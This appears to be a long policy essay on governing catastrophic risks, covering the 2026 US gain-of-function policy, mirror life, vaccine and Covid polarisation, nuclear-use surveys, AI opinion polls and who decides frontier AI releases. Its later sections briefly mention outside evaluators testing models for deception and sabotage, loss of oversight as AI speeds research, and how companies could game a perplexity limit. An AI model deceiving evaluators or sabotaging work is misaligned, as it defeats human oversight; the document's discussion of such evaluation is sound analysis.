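The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if the results could seriously harm society. It applies to any pathogen, whereas earlier rules relied on lists. Before an agency can fund a project that might come close to the ban, a single new review body must examine it. The body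 must publish its members' names and report every year on its recommendations. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya presented the policy as fulfilling a pledge to the American public. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make the country worse at responding to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

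Very little had changed in practice by late 2026. Agencies were supposed to set up the review body by 18 October and send guidance to universities by 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed no NIH guidance on the policy, and the projects the NIH had already flagged remained paused.

### Did the party fight force action?

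There is a good case that oversight improved after the research became a party issue. Critics, government auditors and the biosecurity board had spent years asking for a more open process. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) records that the auditors advised HHS in 2023 to tell the public about the make-up and expertise of its reviewers, and that HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. The 2026 policy requires more than the auditors advised. It also lets the review body check up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work is not dangerous. If it checked the full quarter, a laboratory that filed one false declaration a year would have about a 68 per cent chance of having one checked within four years.

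According to the same audit, however, HHS still had not followed the 2023 advice in December 2025, when the officials who had promised openness had been in charge for most of a year. The new "independent third-party review body" is also less independent than its official title suggests. The agencies that fund the research set it up, its members can include government officials, and those agencies can presumably reject its recommendations. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports that experts are asking who will choose the members and what gap the body fills.

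| Rules | Who decides that a project needs special review | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | NIH | Not clear which projects stopped |
| 2017 process | The agency funding the work | No reviewers' names and no reasons |
| 2024 policy, which never took full effect | The agency funding the work, after checks by the scientist and university | Few details of risky projects |
| 2026 policy | The scientist and university, with checks by the funding agency and the review body | Reviewers' names and yearly reports, once the body exists |

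The opposite argument, that party conflict produced blunt rules and made careful oversight harder, rests mainly on events after May 2025. The government halted tuberculosis projects while, by Ebright's account, dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses continued. It also shelved rules that experts had spent years negotiating, the day before universities were due to start following them. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service could not tell which policy applied in the meantime. If Ebright is right about the NIH's staff, the conflict also deprived politicians of an honest account of the research they were funding, which made that research harder to regulate.

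The wording of the 2026 policy also creates problems. It bans certain research outright, but a footnote says that the benefits of work leading to medical treatments should be weighed against the possible harm. Scientists therefore have to predict how a reviewer will judge that balance. The GAO found no broad agreement on how far this kind of research has directly led to vaccines or treatments, so two competent reviewers could easily reach different answers. Lipsitch told Science that the outcome could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", and Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

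Politicisation should be distinguished from partisan polarisation, because public attention seems to have done most of the good. The 2014 pause followed news of laboratory accidents and needed no party fight, and a Democratic administration tightened the rules in 2024 partly because of worries that Republicans were voicing loudest. Most of the damage came when control of the White House changed hands and the new officials distrusted both the old rules and the people who had written them. Their response in 2025 was blunt partly because the secretive process of 2017 had given them little reason for trust.

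Careful work continued on less famous questions. In August 2026, after six regional listening sessions, the NIH published a draft to replace its 1970s safety guidelines, which followed Asilomar. It then took written comments for two months (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). In November it told NIH-funded researchers that from July 2027 they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that comply with a new national screening policy. Neither step had much to do with who was to blame for Covid-19, which may be why officials could take them through ordinary procedures.

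The gain-of-function policy could still disappear as quickly as the last one, because it rests on an executive order and the government's power over its own grants. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law. Universities with federal funding must report dangerous projects paid for by others, but a private company without federal money need only consider doing so. In March 2025, senators and representatives introduced bills to create an independent oversight board. Such a law would be harder for the next president to undo, but it would probably need votes from both parties.

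### A warning before anyone had taken sides

In December 2024, the same month as the House subcommittee's competing reports, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in Science. They feared that a mirror bacterium could slip past the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could eat it. They thought building one was at least a decade away. They asked scientists not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

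The warning about mirror life led to scientific meetings rather than hearings. Scientists discussed it at the Asilomar anniversary in February 2025, in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. That year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Researchers still disagreed about the point at which work should stop. Some mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and a ban that covered too early a stage of research would block those drugs too.

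Timing partly explains the calm. There was no accident to investigate and no grant for a senator to question a witness about, and few laboratories had much to lose. Leo Szilard also tried to keep fission research quiet before the atomic bomb existed, but in 1939 he was asking rivals to give up a discovery within reach as war approached. Scientists gave up much less by forgoing a mirror bacterium that was ten years away. Restraint will be harder to maintain if the work becomes cheap, or if one country suspects another of continuing it.

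In a footnote, the US government's July 2026 policy includes the creation of mirror organisms among the harmful outcomes for which it forbids funding. Scientists remain divided over whether a ban is right at this stage, and Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against the research. Hardly anyone seems to have argued about the footnote in public, so it has avoided hostility from either party but has also had little democratic scrutiny. The parties have not divided over mirror organisms, but the footnote ties the issue to gain-of-function research, over which they have. A future president who scrapped the gain-of-function policy would also end the federal funding ban on mirror organisms, perhaps without meaning to.

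## Do voters judge catastrophic risks worse than the people in charge?

Some people want to keep party politics away from mirror life, AI and other dangerous technologies because they think party conflict distorts judgement. Others think experts and officials are more careful than the public to begin with. These claims need different evidence. If party conflict is the problem, ordinary people may judge a risk well enough until the parties take sides, whereas a public that is already reckless would stay reckless even if the parties agreed.

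### Two vaccines

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex, and both can cause cancer. In the 1990s American states began to require a hepatitis B vaccine for school, and hardly anyone objected. The drug company Merck launched an HPV vaccine, Gardasil, in 2006. Dozens of state legislatures considered making it compulsory, and all but one rejected the idea. At the time of these debates, more than 90 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine.

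Kahan and Landrum's *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (2017) attributes much of the difference to the routes the two vaccines took. State legislatures had long let public health boards decide which vaccines were required for school. The boards added the hepatitis B vaccine after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, recommended it. Lobby groups had little chance of influencing a board, so they had little reason to make a fuss, and most parents probably heard about the vaccine from their child's doctor.

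Merck was in more of a hurry, possibly because a rival was about to launch its own HPV vaccine. It asked for fast-track approval, which limited Gardasil to girls at first because only women faced a known risk serious enough to justify the rush. Newspapers therefore had a story about vaccinating 11-year-old girls against a sexually transmitted disease. Merck also paid for a national campaign for state laws requiring the vaccine, through a group known for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. In Texas it gave money to the Republican governor, Rick Perry, who ordered that schoolgirls be vaccinated. The legislature overturned the order before anyone had received a dose. Religious conservative groups had earlier promised not to oppose the vaccine as long as nobody tried to make it compulsory.

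People can rarely check medical evidence themselves, so they rely on those they trust, who tend to share their values. Once a view on a vaccine becomes a mark of belonging to one side, disagreeing with that side can lose someone friends, while being wrong about the vaccine does them very little harm. Kahan calls this cultural cognition. In a 2010 experiment, he and his colleagues gave people arguments for and against the HPV vaccine from fictional experts. People became more divided when an expert who seemed to share their values argued for the view they already leaned towards and an expert with opposite values argued against it. When the experts swapped sides, the division disappeared.

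The experiment is better evidence than the comparison of the two vaccines, because the vaccines differ in other ways. Doctors now give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, for instance, which makes it easier to forget how the disease spreads. The HPV dispute also did less lasting damage than first seemed likely. By 2023 about three-quarters of American teenagers had received at least one dose, although few states required the vaccine.

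A company started the HPV fight for commercial reasons, so it would be odd to blame voters for it. The quiet route relied on delegated power, which legislatures could have taken back at any time. It also depended on politicians leaving the experts alone. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. That December their replacements voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose for every newborn.

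The CDC also replaced its public statement that the evidence showed no link between vaccines and autism with one that stressed uncertainty. In an experiment that Nautilus reported, researchers showed more than 2,900 American adults one version or the other. Those who read the newer version thought vaccines were riskier than those who read the older one did. If voters misjudge a danger after reading an official statement, the officials who issued it share the blame.

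### Counting deaths by party

Covid-19 is a harsher test, because people who misjudged it could die. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter registrations from 2017. It estimated how many people registered with each party would have died in normal times, adjusting for age and place, and counted the deaths above that number.

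From March 2020 to December 2021, the excess death rate was 2.8 percentage points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. There was no clear gap between the parties before May 2021, when vaccines became available to every adult. Afterwards the gap was 7.7 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 6 to 9, and the Republican rate was 43 per cent higher. These figures imply about 18 extra deaths for every 100 expected among Democrats and about 26 among Republicans.

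Republicans and Democrats differ in many ways that affect health, but most of those differences existed before May 2021 and did not produce a gap then. The gap was also wider in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated. This makes differences in vaccination the most plausible explanation. But Wallace and colleagues did not know who had taken the vaccine or what each person had died of. Their study covers only two states, and the gap was mostly in Ohio.

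Other studies find a similar but less clear pattern. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that people's politics became a consistent predictor of their risk of death only after 2020. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* compares counties instead of individuals. Democratic-leaning cities suffered first, but by the winter of 2020–21 Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times as high as Democratic-leaning ones. Most people could not yet get a vaccine, so governors' rules probably mattered as well as individuals' beliefs. In Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed the danger, *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found higher peaks of excess deaths in municipalities that gave him more votes.

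This evidence strongly suggests that partisan polarisation can kill people. It gives less support to leaving decisions to politicians without much public say, because politicians were among the main sources of the bad advice.

### Does a party label change minds about AI?

Experiments on other subjects show that a political label can greatly change people's views on a policy. In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), students judged welfare proposals that were either generous or harsh. Without a label, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the harsh one. When told which party supported a proposal, they mostly followed their party, even against their usual views. They also denied that the label had influenced them. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found a similar effect among real voters in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Many Republicans moved left when told that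 Donald Trump supported a liberal policy, and right when told he supported a conservative one.

People pay less attention to party labels when they have other information. In a 2011 study by John Bullock, voters who read a detailed description of a policy gave its content at least as much weight as the parties' positions. Most voters have little detailed information about frontier AI, so party labels may sway them quite easily.

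Surveys show what partisans think about AI now, but not how a party label would change their views. In September 2026, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The parties' supporters gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but differed over the environment and competition with other countries. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center calls the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" striking, given how much the parties disagree about nearly everything else.

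People may divide over remedies before they divide over the danger. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local politicians and officials from 2022 and 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected fairly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about regulating it. Support for regulation rose in 2023, and a majority of the Republicans came to favour it. People who agree about a danger can still bargain over the remedy, whereas many Americans could not agree on how dangerous Covid-19 was.

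Experts are prone to all of this too. Kahan and Landrum expect the people who understand science best to be the most polarised on a disputed risk, because they are better at finding reasons for what their side believes. A later Swedish replication of one of Kahan's best-known experiments confirmed that politics biases people's reading of data, but did not find that the bias was stronger in numerate people. In 2016 Kahan and several colleagues gave legal problems that touched on politics to about 250 American judges, as well as to lawyers, law students and members of the public. The public divided along political lines, while judges of different outlooks mostly agreed about the law. But the judges also divided when they were asked about risks such as climate change.

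If the same holds for engineers, their training will help them agree on how likely a reactor or an AI model is to fail, but not necessarily on how much danger is acceptable. Dahl thought experts had no special right to make that second judgment.

### Would Americans drop the bomb?

The best support for the belief that the public is reckless comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino showed about 750 Americans a made-up news report. In the report, al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and the US president could destroy it with either nuclear or conventional weapons. Either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. The experimenters varied only the chance that each strike would work.

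When both strikes had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half preferred the nuclear one, and 77 per cent said they would approve if the president had already used nuclear weapons. Most of those who rejected the nuclear strike when the odds were equal seem to have had practical objections, such as setting a precedent, rather than a moral rule against ever using nuclear weapons.

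For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino surveyed several hundred Americans in 2015 about an imaginary war in which Iran attacks an American warship and the United States invades and gets bogged down. The United States can either fight on to Tehran and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent preferred it when it would kill 2 million. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve of killing the 2 million if the president ordered it. Support was higher, at 67 per cent, for a conventional bombing raid that would kill 100,000 people, so people were somewhat reluctant to use nuclear weapons in particular.

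These results are alarming, but they measure what people say in a short survey. The respondents knew that nobody would die. They also had to accept that the bomb would work and that the only alternative was an invasion with heavy casualties. In a real war, they would hear people dispute both points. But real wars also produce anger and fear that a survey cannot. In August 1945, just after American planes destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 85 per cent of Americans polled by Gallup approved of the bombings.

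### Are officials more careful?

None of the experiments shows that officials would choose differently from the public. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) provides the clearest evidence that they might. It examines war games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972, in which players were usually very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when they were losing. But war games, like experiments, may not show what people would do in a real war, and presidents and their advisers seriously considered using nuclear weapons several times in the same period. A few officials decided in secret to carry out the only nuclear attacks in history, and the public approved afterwards.

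*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer, tests the general belief that leaders think differently from everyone else. Kertzer pooled 162 pairs of results from studies that ran the same experiment on political elites, such as legislators and officials, and on ordinary people. If elites are calmer or more expert, a change in the scenario should affect them differently from the public, but in most pairs the effects were about the same.

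Kertzer also examined 43 years of American foreign policy surveys. Leaders and the public often disagreed, but much of the difference came from the leaders' demographics. Leaders were more likely to be men and to have degrees, for example, and members of the public with the same characteristics tended to answer as the leaders did.

Few officials take part in surveys, so the pooled experiments rely on small samples, which can hide real differences. The experiments also measure how far a new fact moves people, not where they started. Suppose a promise of fewer American casualties raises support for a strike from 10 to 20 per cent among officials and from 50 to 60 per cent among the public. The effect is 10 points in both groups, but a majority of the public now favours the strike and only a fifth of officials do. Kertzer's findings make it unlikely that officials reason in some special way,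 but officials could still be more or less cautious than the public.

### With AI the public is the worried side

Pew Research Center compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. About half of the public, but 15 per cent of the experts, felt more concerned than excited about AI. The public was no more positive in June 2026, when 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026).

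In the 2025 report, 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Letting experts decide about AI may therefore not lead to lighter regulation.

Insiders also expect AI to become much more capable. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. The 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults had similar views of what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Staff expected AI to do 75 per cent of their own work by 2030, while Americans with jobs expected 28 per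 cent.

Those questions were about ability and jobs, not disaster, but the answers suggest that most people's worry about AI does not come from expecting a superhuman machine soon. If insiders are right about how fast AI will improve, voters may even be underestimating what could go wrong.

In September 2026, the news site Politico polled 2,064 adults about the risk of disaster from AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, for a total of 63 per cent. The total was 70 per cent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent among Trump voters, a small gap by American standards.

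It is hard to say whether the public worries too much or too little about an AI catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. In a forecasting tournament the year before, specialists put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events put it at about 0.4 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and barely changed their estimates. Nobody can yet check these estimates, so disagreeing with them doesn't show that the public is wrong.

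The people in charge of AI may be no less frightened of it than voters are. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that September for the leading American companies to slow down together, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. But a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival, so its managers can share the public's fears and still keep building. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Voters and the people who control AI may therefore differ less in their judgement than in what they would lose by stopping.

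### What is a poll answer worth?

Support for caution depends a lot on which drawbacks the poll question mentions. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86 per cent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll from the previous winter, in which four in five voters preferred careful development to a fast advance that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. The Fox question did not present losing the lead as a consequence of being careful. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that when one question in a Politico poll raised that possibility, people divided over whether slowing down was acceptable.

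| The choice | The answer |
|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86 per cent for, 9 per cent against |
| Careful development, or a fast advance to stay ahead of China (Balara) | About 80 per cent careful, 20 per cent fast |
| A pause because AI is already good enough, or more development for its benefits (The Express Tribune) | 48 per cent pause, 31 per cent continue |
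| Slowing down to reduce the risk, even if the country might fall behind (Goddard) | Divided |

A politician could honestly quote whichever row suited her. The AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from a group that campaigns on AI policy, points out that pollsters have rarely asked people to weigh each approach against its drawbacks. Someone seeing a question for the first time can state an opinion, but a considered judgement takes longer and requires hearing the best arguments on each side and learning each option's drawbacks.

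Some surveys come closer to this. The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, usually gives people a short briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before asking what they think. In its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds* (2026), Republicans and Democrats agreed on more than a dozen issues that Congress had failed to settle, including the risks of AI. On average, respondents guessed that elected officials make the decision most Americans would make only 35 per cent of the time. Panels that meet for days can examine an issue in more depth, though few people get to sit on one.

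A vote is different again, because voters choose between candidates who each bring a whole set of policies. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from early that summer. In it, 27 per cent thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked other issues higher.

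The poll's title says they don't care, but there are kinder explanations. A voter may see no difference between the candidates on AI, or think that no politician can do anything about it. Some people may also tell a pollster that extinction is likely as a way of saying that they dislike AI. Whatever the reason, a politician has little to fear from an opinion that does not decide votes. The theory of pandering assumes that she loses her job if she defies the public, so on AI she may have been free to ignore a large majority. (The campaigns before the November 2026 elections made that less comfortable in some places.)

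### When less accurate people are safer

Experts may be much better than the public at estimating a danger but also more willing to accept it. If so, excluding the public makes the decision more dangerous even though the estimate behind it is more accurate.

As a made-up example, suppose a company builds two AI models a year. One has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe and the other a 1 in 100,000 chance. The developers know which is which, but they accept any risk below 1 in 100, so they release both. Voters accept far less risk but are bad at telling the models apart. They refuse the dangerous one 70 per cent of the time and the safer one 40 per cent of the time.

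| Who decides | Dangerous model released | Safe model released | Chance of catastrophe a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Always | Always | About 0.2 per cent |
| Voters | 30 per cent of the time | 60 per cent of the time | About 0.06 per cent |
| Experts applying the voters' limit | Never | Always | 0.001 per cent |

The voters make worse estimates but still cut the risk by about 70 per cent. However, they often block a model that would have been fine. Alesina and Tabellini's division of labour, in which politicians set the goal and experts meet it, works best here, as long as the experts apply the public's limit and not their own. If developers were already as cautious as the voters, involving the voters would only add mistakes.

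Voters may also slow down the wrong thing. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans (Anthropic, 2026), the most common fear about AI was losing jobs, which 64 per cent mentioned. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent more about AI agents acting on their own. A majority that wants to slow AI might therefore ban a local data centre, which would do little about a company testing a dangerous model elsewhere. Nor does a country make the world safer by holding back a model that a less careful rival then builds.

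It matters a great deal whether voters can only block a decision or can also force one. In the nuclear surveys the public looks more willing to attack than one would hope, but giving Congress a veto over a first strike could not start a war that the president did not want. When the danger lies in acting, requiring two groups to agree gives roughly the caution of the more careful group, so nobody needs to know in advance which group that is. With vaccines the danger lies in not acting, so a veto, such as a legislature's refusal to require the HPV vaccine, does harm.

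## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is deployed?

Neither American voters nor Congress has a veto over frontier AI. No federal law makes a company get a permit before it releases a model, so the company decides unless the executive branch steps in. The European Union has passed a law that gives developers duties, but they don't need a permit there either. As of December 2026, the decision depends on several arrangements:

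| Arrangement | Tactic | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who sees the evidence | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks, with outside evaluators | Delegation, though no legislature chose it | The company | Staff and the evaluators it admits; the public sees an edited version | The company |
| Shared limits on capability (proposed) | Fixed rules | The companies that agree to them | Undecided | The companies |
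| US testing before release, with export controls behind it | Delegation and securitisation | Officials, case by case | The company and officials | The executive branch, or Congress by passing a law |
| Use inside the company only | Keeping the question off the public agenda | The company | Staff, and evaluators if the company admits them | The company |
| EU AI Act | Delegation by a legislature | Companies propose a level and the European Commission judges it | The Commission, on request | The Commission, the EU courts or the legislature |

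There is also the claim that a race with China leaves no choice, which American politicians use against proposals to slow down.

### Companies that write their own rules

A safety framework is a document in which a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, the results that would count as a warning, and the safeguards it will then add. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework resembles a nuclear regulator's rulebook, except that the company writes the rules, runs many of the tests and judges the results. Politicians never formally gave companies this power, and they cannot replace the people who hold it.

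Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, where government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and inspectors check that companies comply. AI companies mostly govern themselves under voluntary commitments, and Özcan finds that the companies define only loosely what would make them act and what they would do.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much judgement this leaves to the company. Part of the report assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because people may lose track of what they are building once AI does most of the building. In the public version, Anthropic said that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate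 was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

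A measurement of 1.97 is too close to the threshold of 2 to show with much confidence whether it has been crossed. If the true figure is as likely to be above 1.97 as below it, with a typical error of 0.2, there is about a 44 per cent chance that it exceeds 2. At the moment, the company decides how likely a crossing must be before it counts as a warning.

### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Before GPT-5 launched, outside testers examined whether it could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to embed evaluators in their companies.

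Anthropic set out its terms in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

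Comparing METR to a bank examiner overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot send her away. METR can criticise a launch but can't stop one, and it presumably keeps its access only as long as the company allows. Delaying a warning can also matter more than redacting it, since a warning that arrives a month after a launch comes too late to affect it.

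The evaluators have some independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although the companies supply access and free use of their models. METR can therefore risk annoying a company more easily than a paid consultant could. But if every company shut an evaluator out, it would have much less to evaluate.

On 5 November, METR published the results of its closest look at Anthropic. Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

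Readers cannot check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had promised in October to keep redactions narrow, but that promise may not have applied to this assessment. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted information.

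### The case for keeping the evidence confidential

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. A week later White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf. White wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

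Anthropic has a good safety argument for not publishing the missing pages. If they explain how the company doubled its pace, publishing them could help a less careful rival do the same. Publication would then inform the public about the race but also speed it up.

However, the argument is about rival developers, and Byrne's committee isn't one. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Each extra reader on a committee adds to the risk of a leak. But British parliamentarians on the Intelligence and Security Committee already read secret material, so legislators can oversee a sensitive subject without publishing everything they learn.

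Outsiders also can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or only the company, as happened with the Atomic Energy Commission's files on radiation experiments. A partial remedy is to let an outsider judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR read the unredacted version and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely only on Anthropic.

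Companies sometimes decide that disclosure matters more than secrecy. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of how the company's models had improved. He admitted that the measurements gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

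### A speed limit for models

Those measurements supported a proposal for fixed rules. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

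OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has *N* tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

The part inside the brackets is called the loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between five equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a limit would bar companies from training a model that scored below a certain figure until they met a safety condition.

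A number is harder to dispute than a written promise. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss, a model's prediction error, has remained a useful measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete. But companies measure loss after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. This misses the gains from the next stage, reinforcement learning, when the model learns to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

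Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

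*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a company could game a perplexity limit by building a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice this, but a company could do something subtler. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 5 learns to give a probability of one in a billion to 1 per cent of the tokens that actually come next in a text. Its perplexity rises to about 6, although it may be almost as useful as before.

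Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep inventing better training methods while the limit held. Models could then improve very quickly when the limit was loosened or a company broke it. They support the proposal anyway, because it would slow development now and people could improve the rule later. But they want a competent third party to enforce it, with the right to read a company's algorithms and training data. A fixed rule would therefore still need people with delegated power to interpret it.

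Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Altman (2026) had also written in *Our principles* in April that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and "not just" be made by AI companies. If the companies choose the limit themselves, they will have answered a political question in technical form, which Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) identify as depoliticisation in *Agentic AI*. A perplexity of 5 does not show how likely a disaster is or whether the benefits justify the risk.

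### "Whoever wins AI wins"

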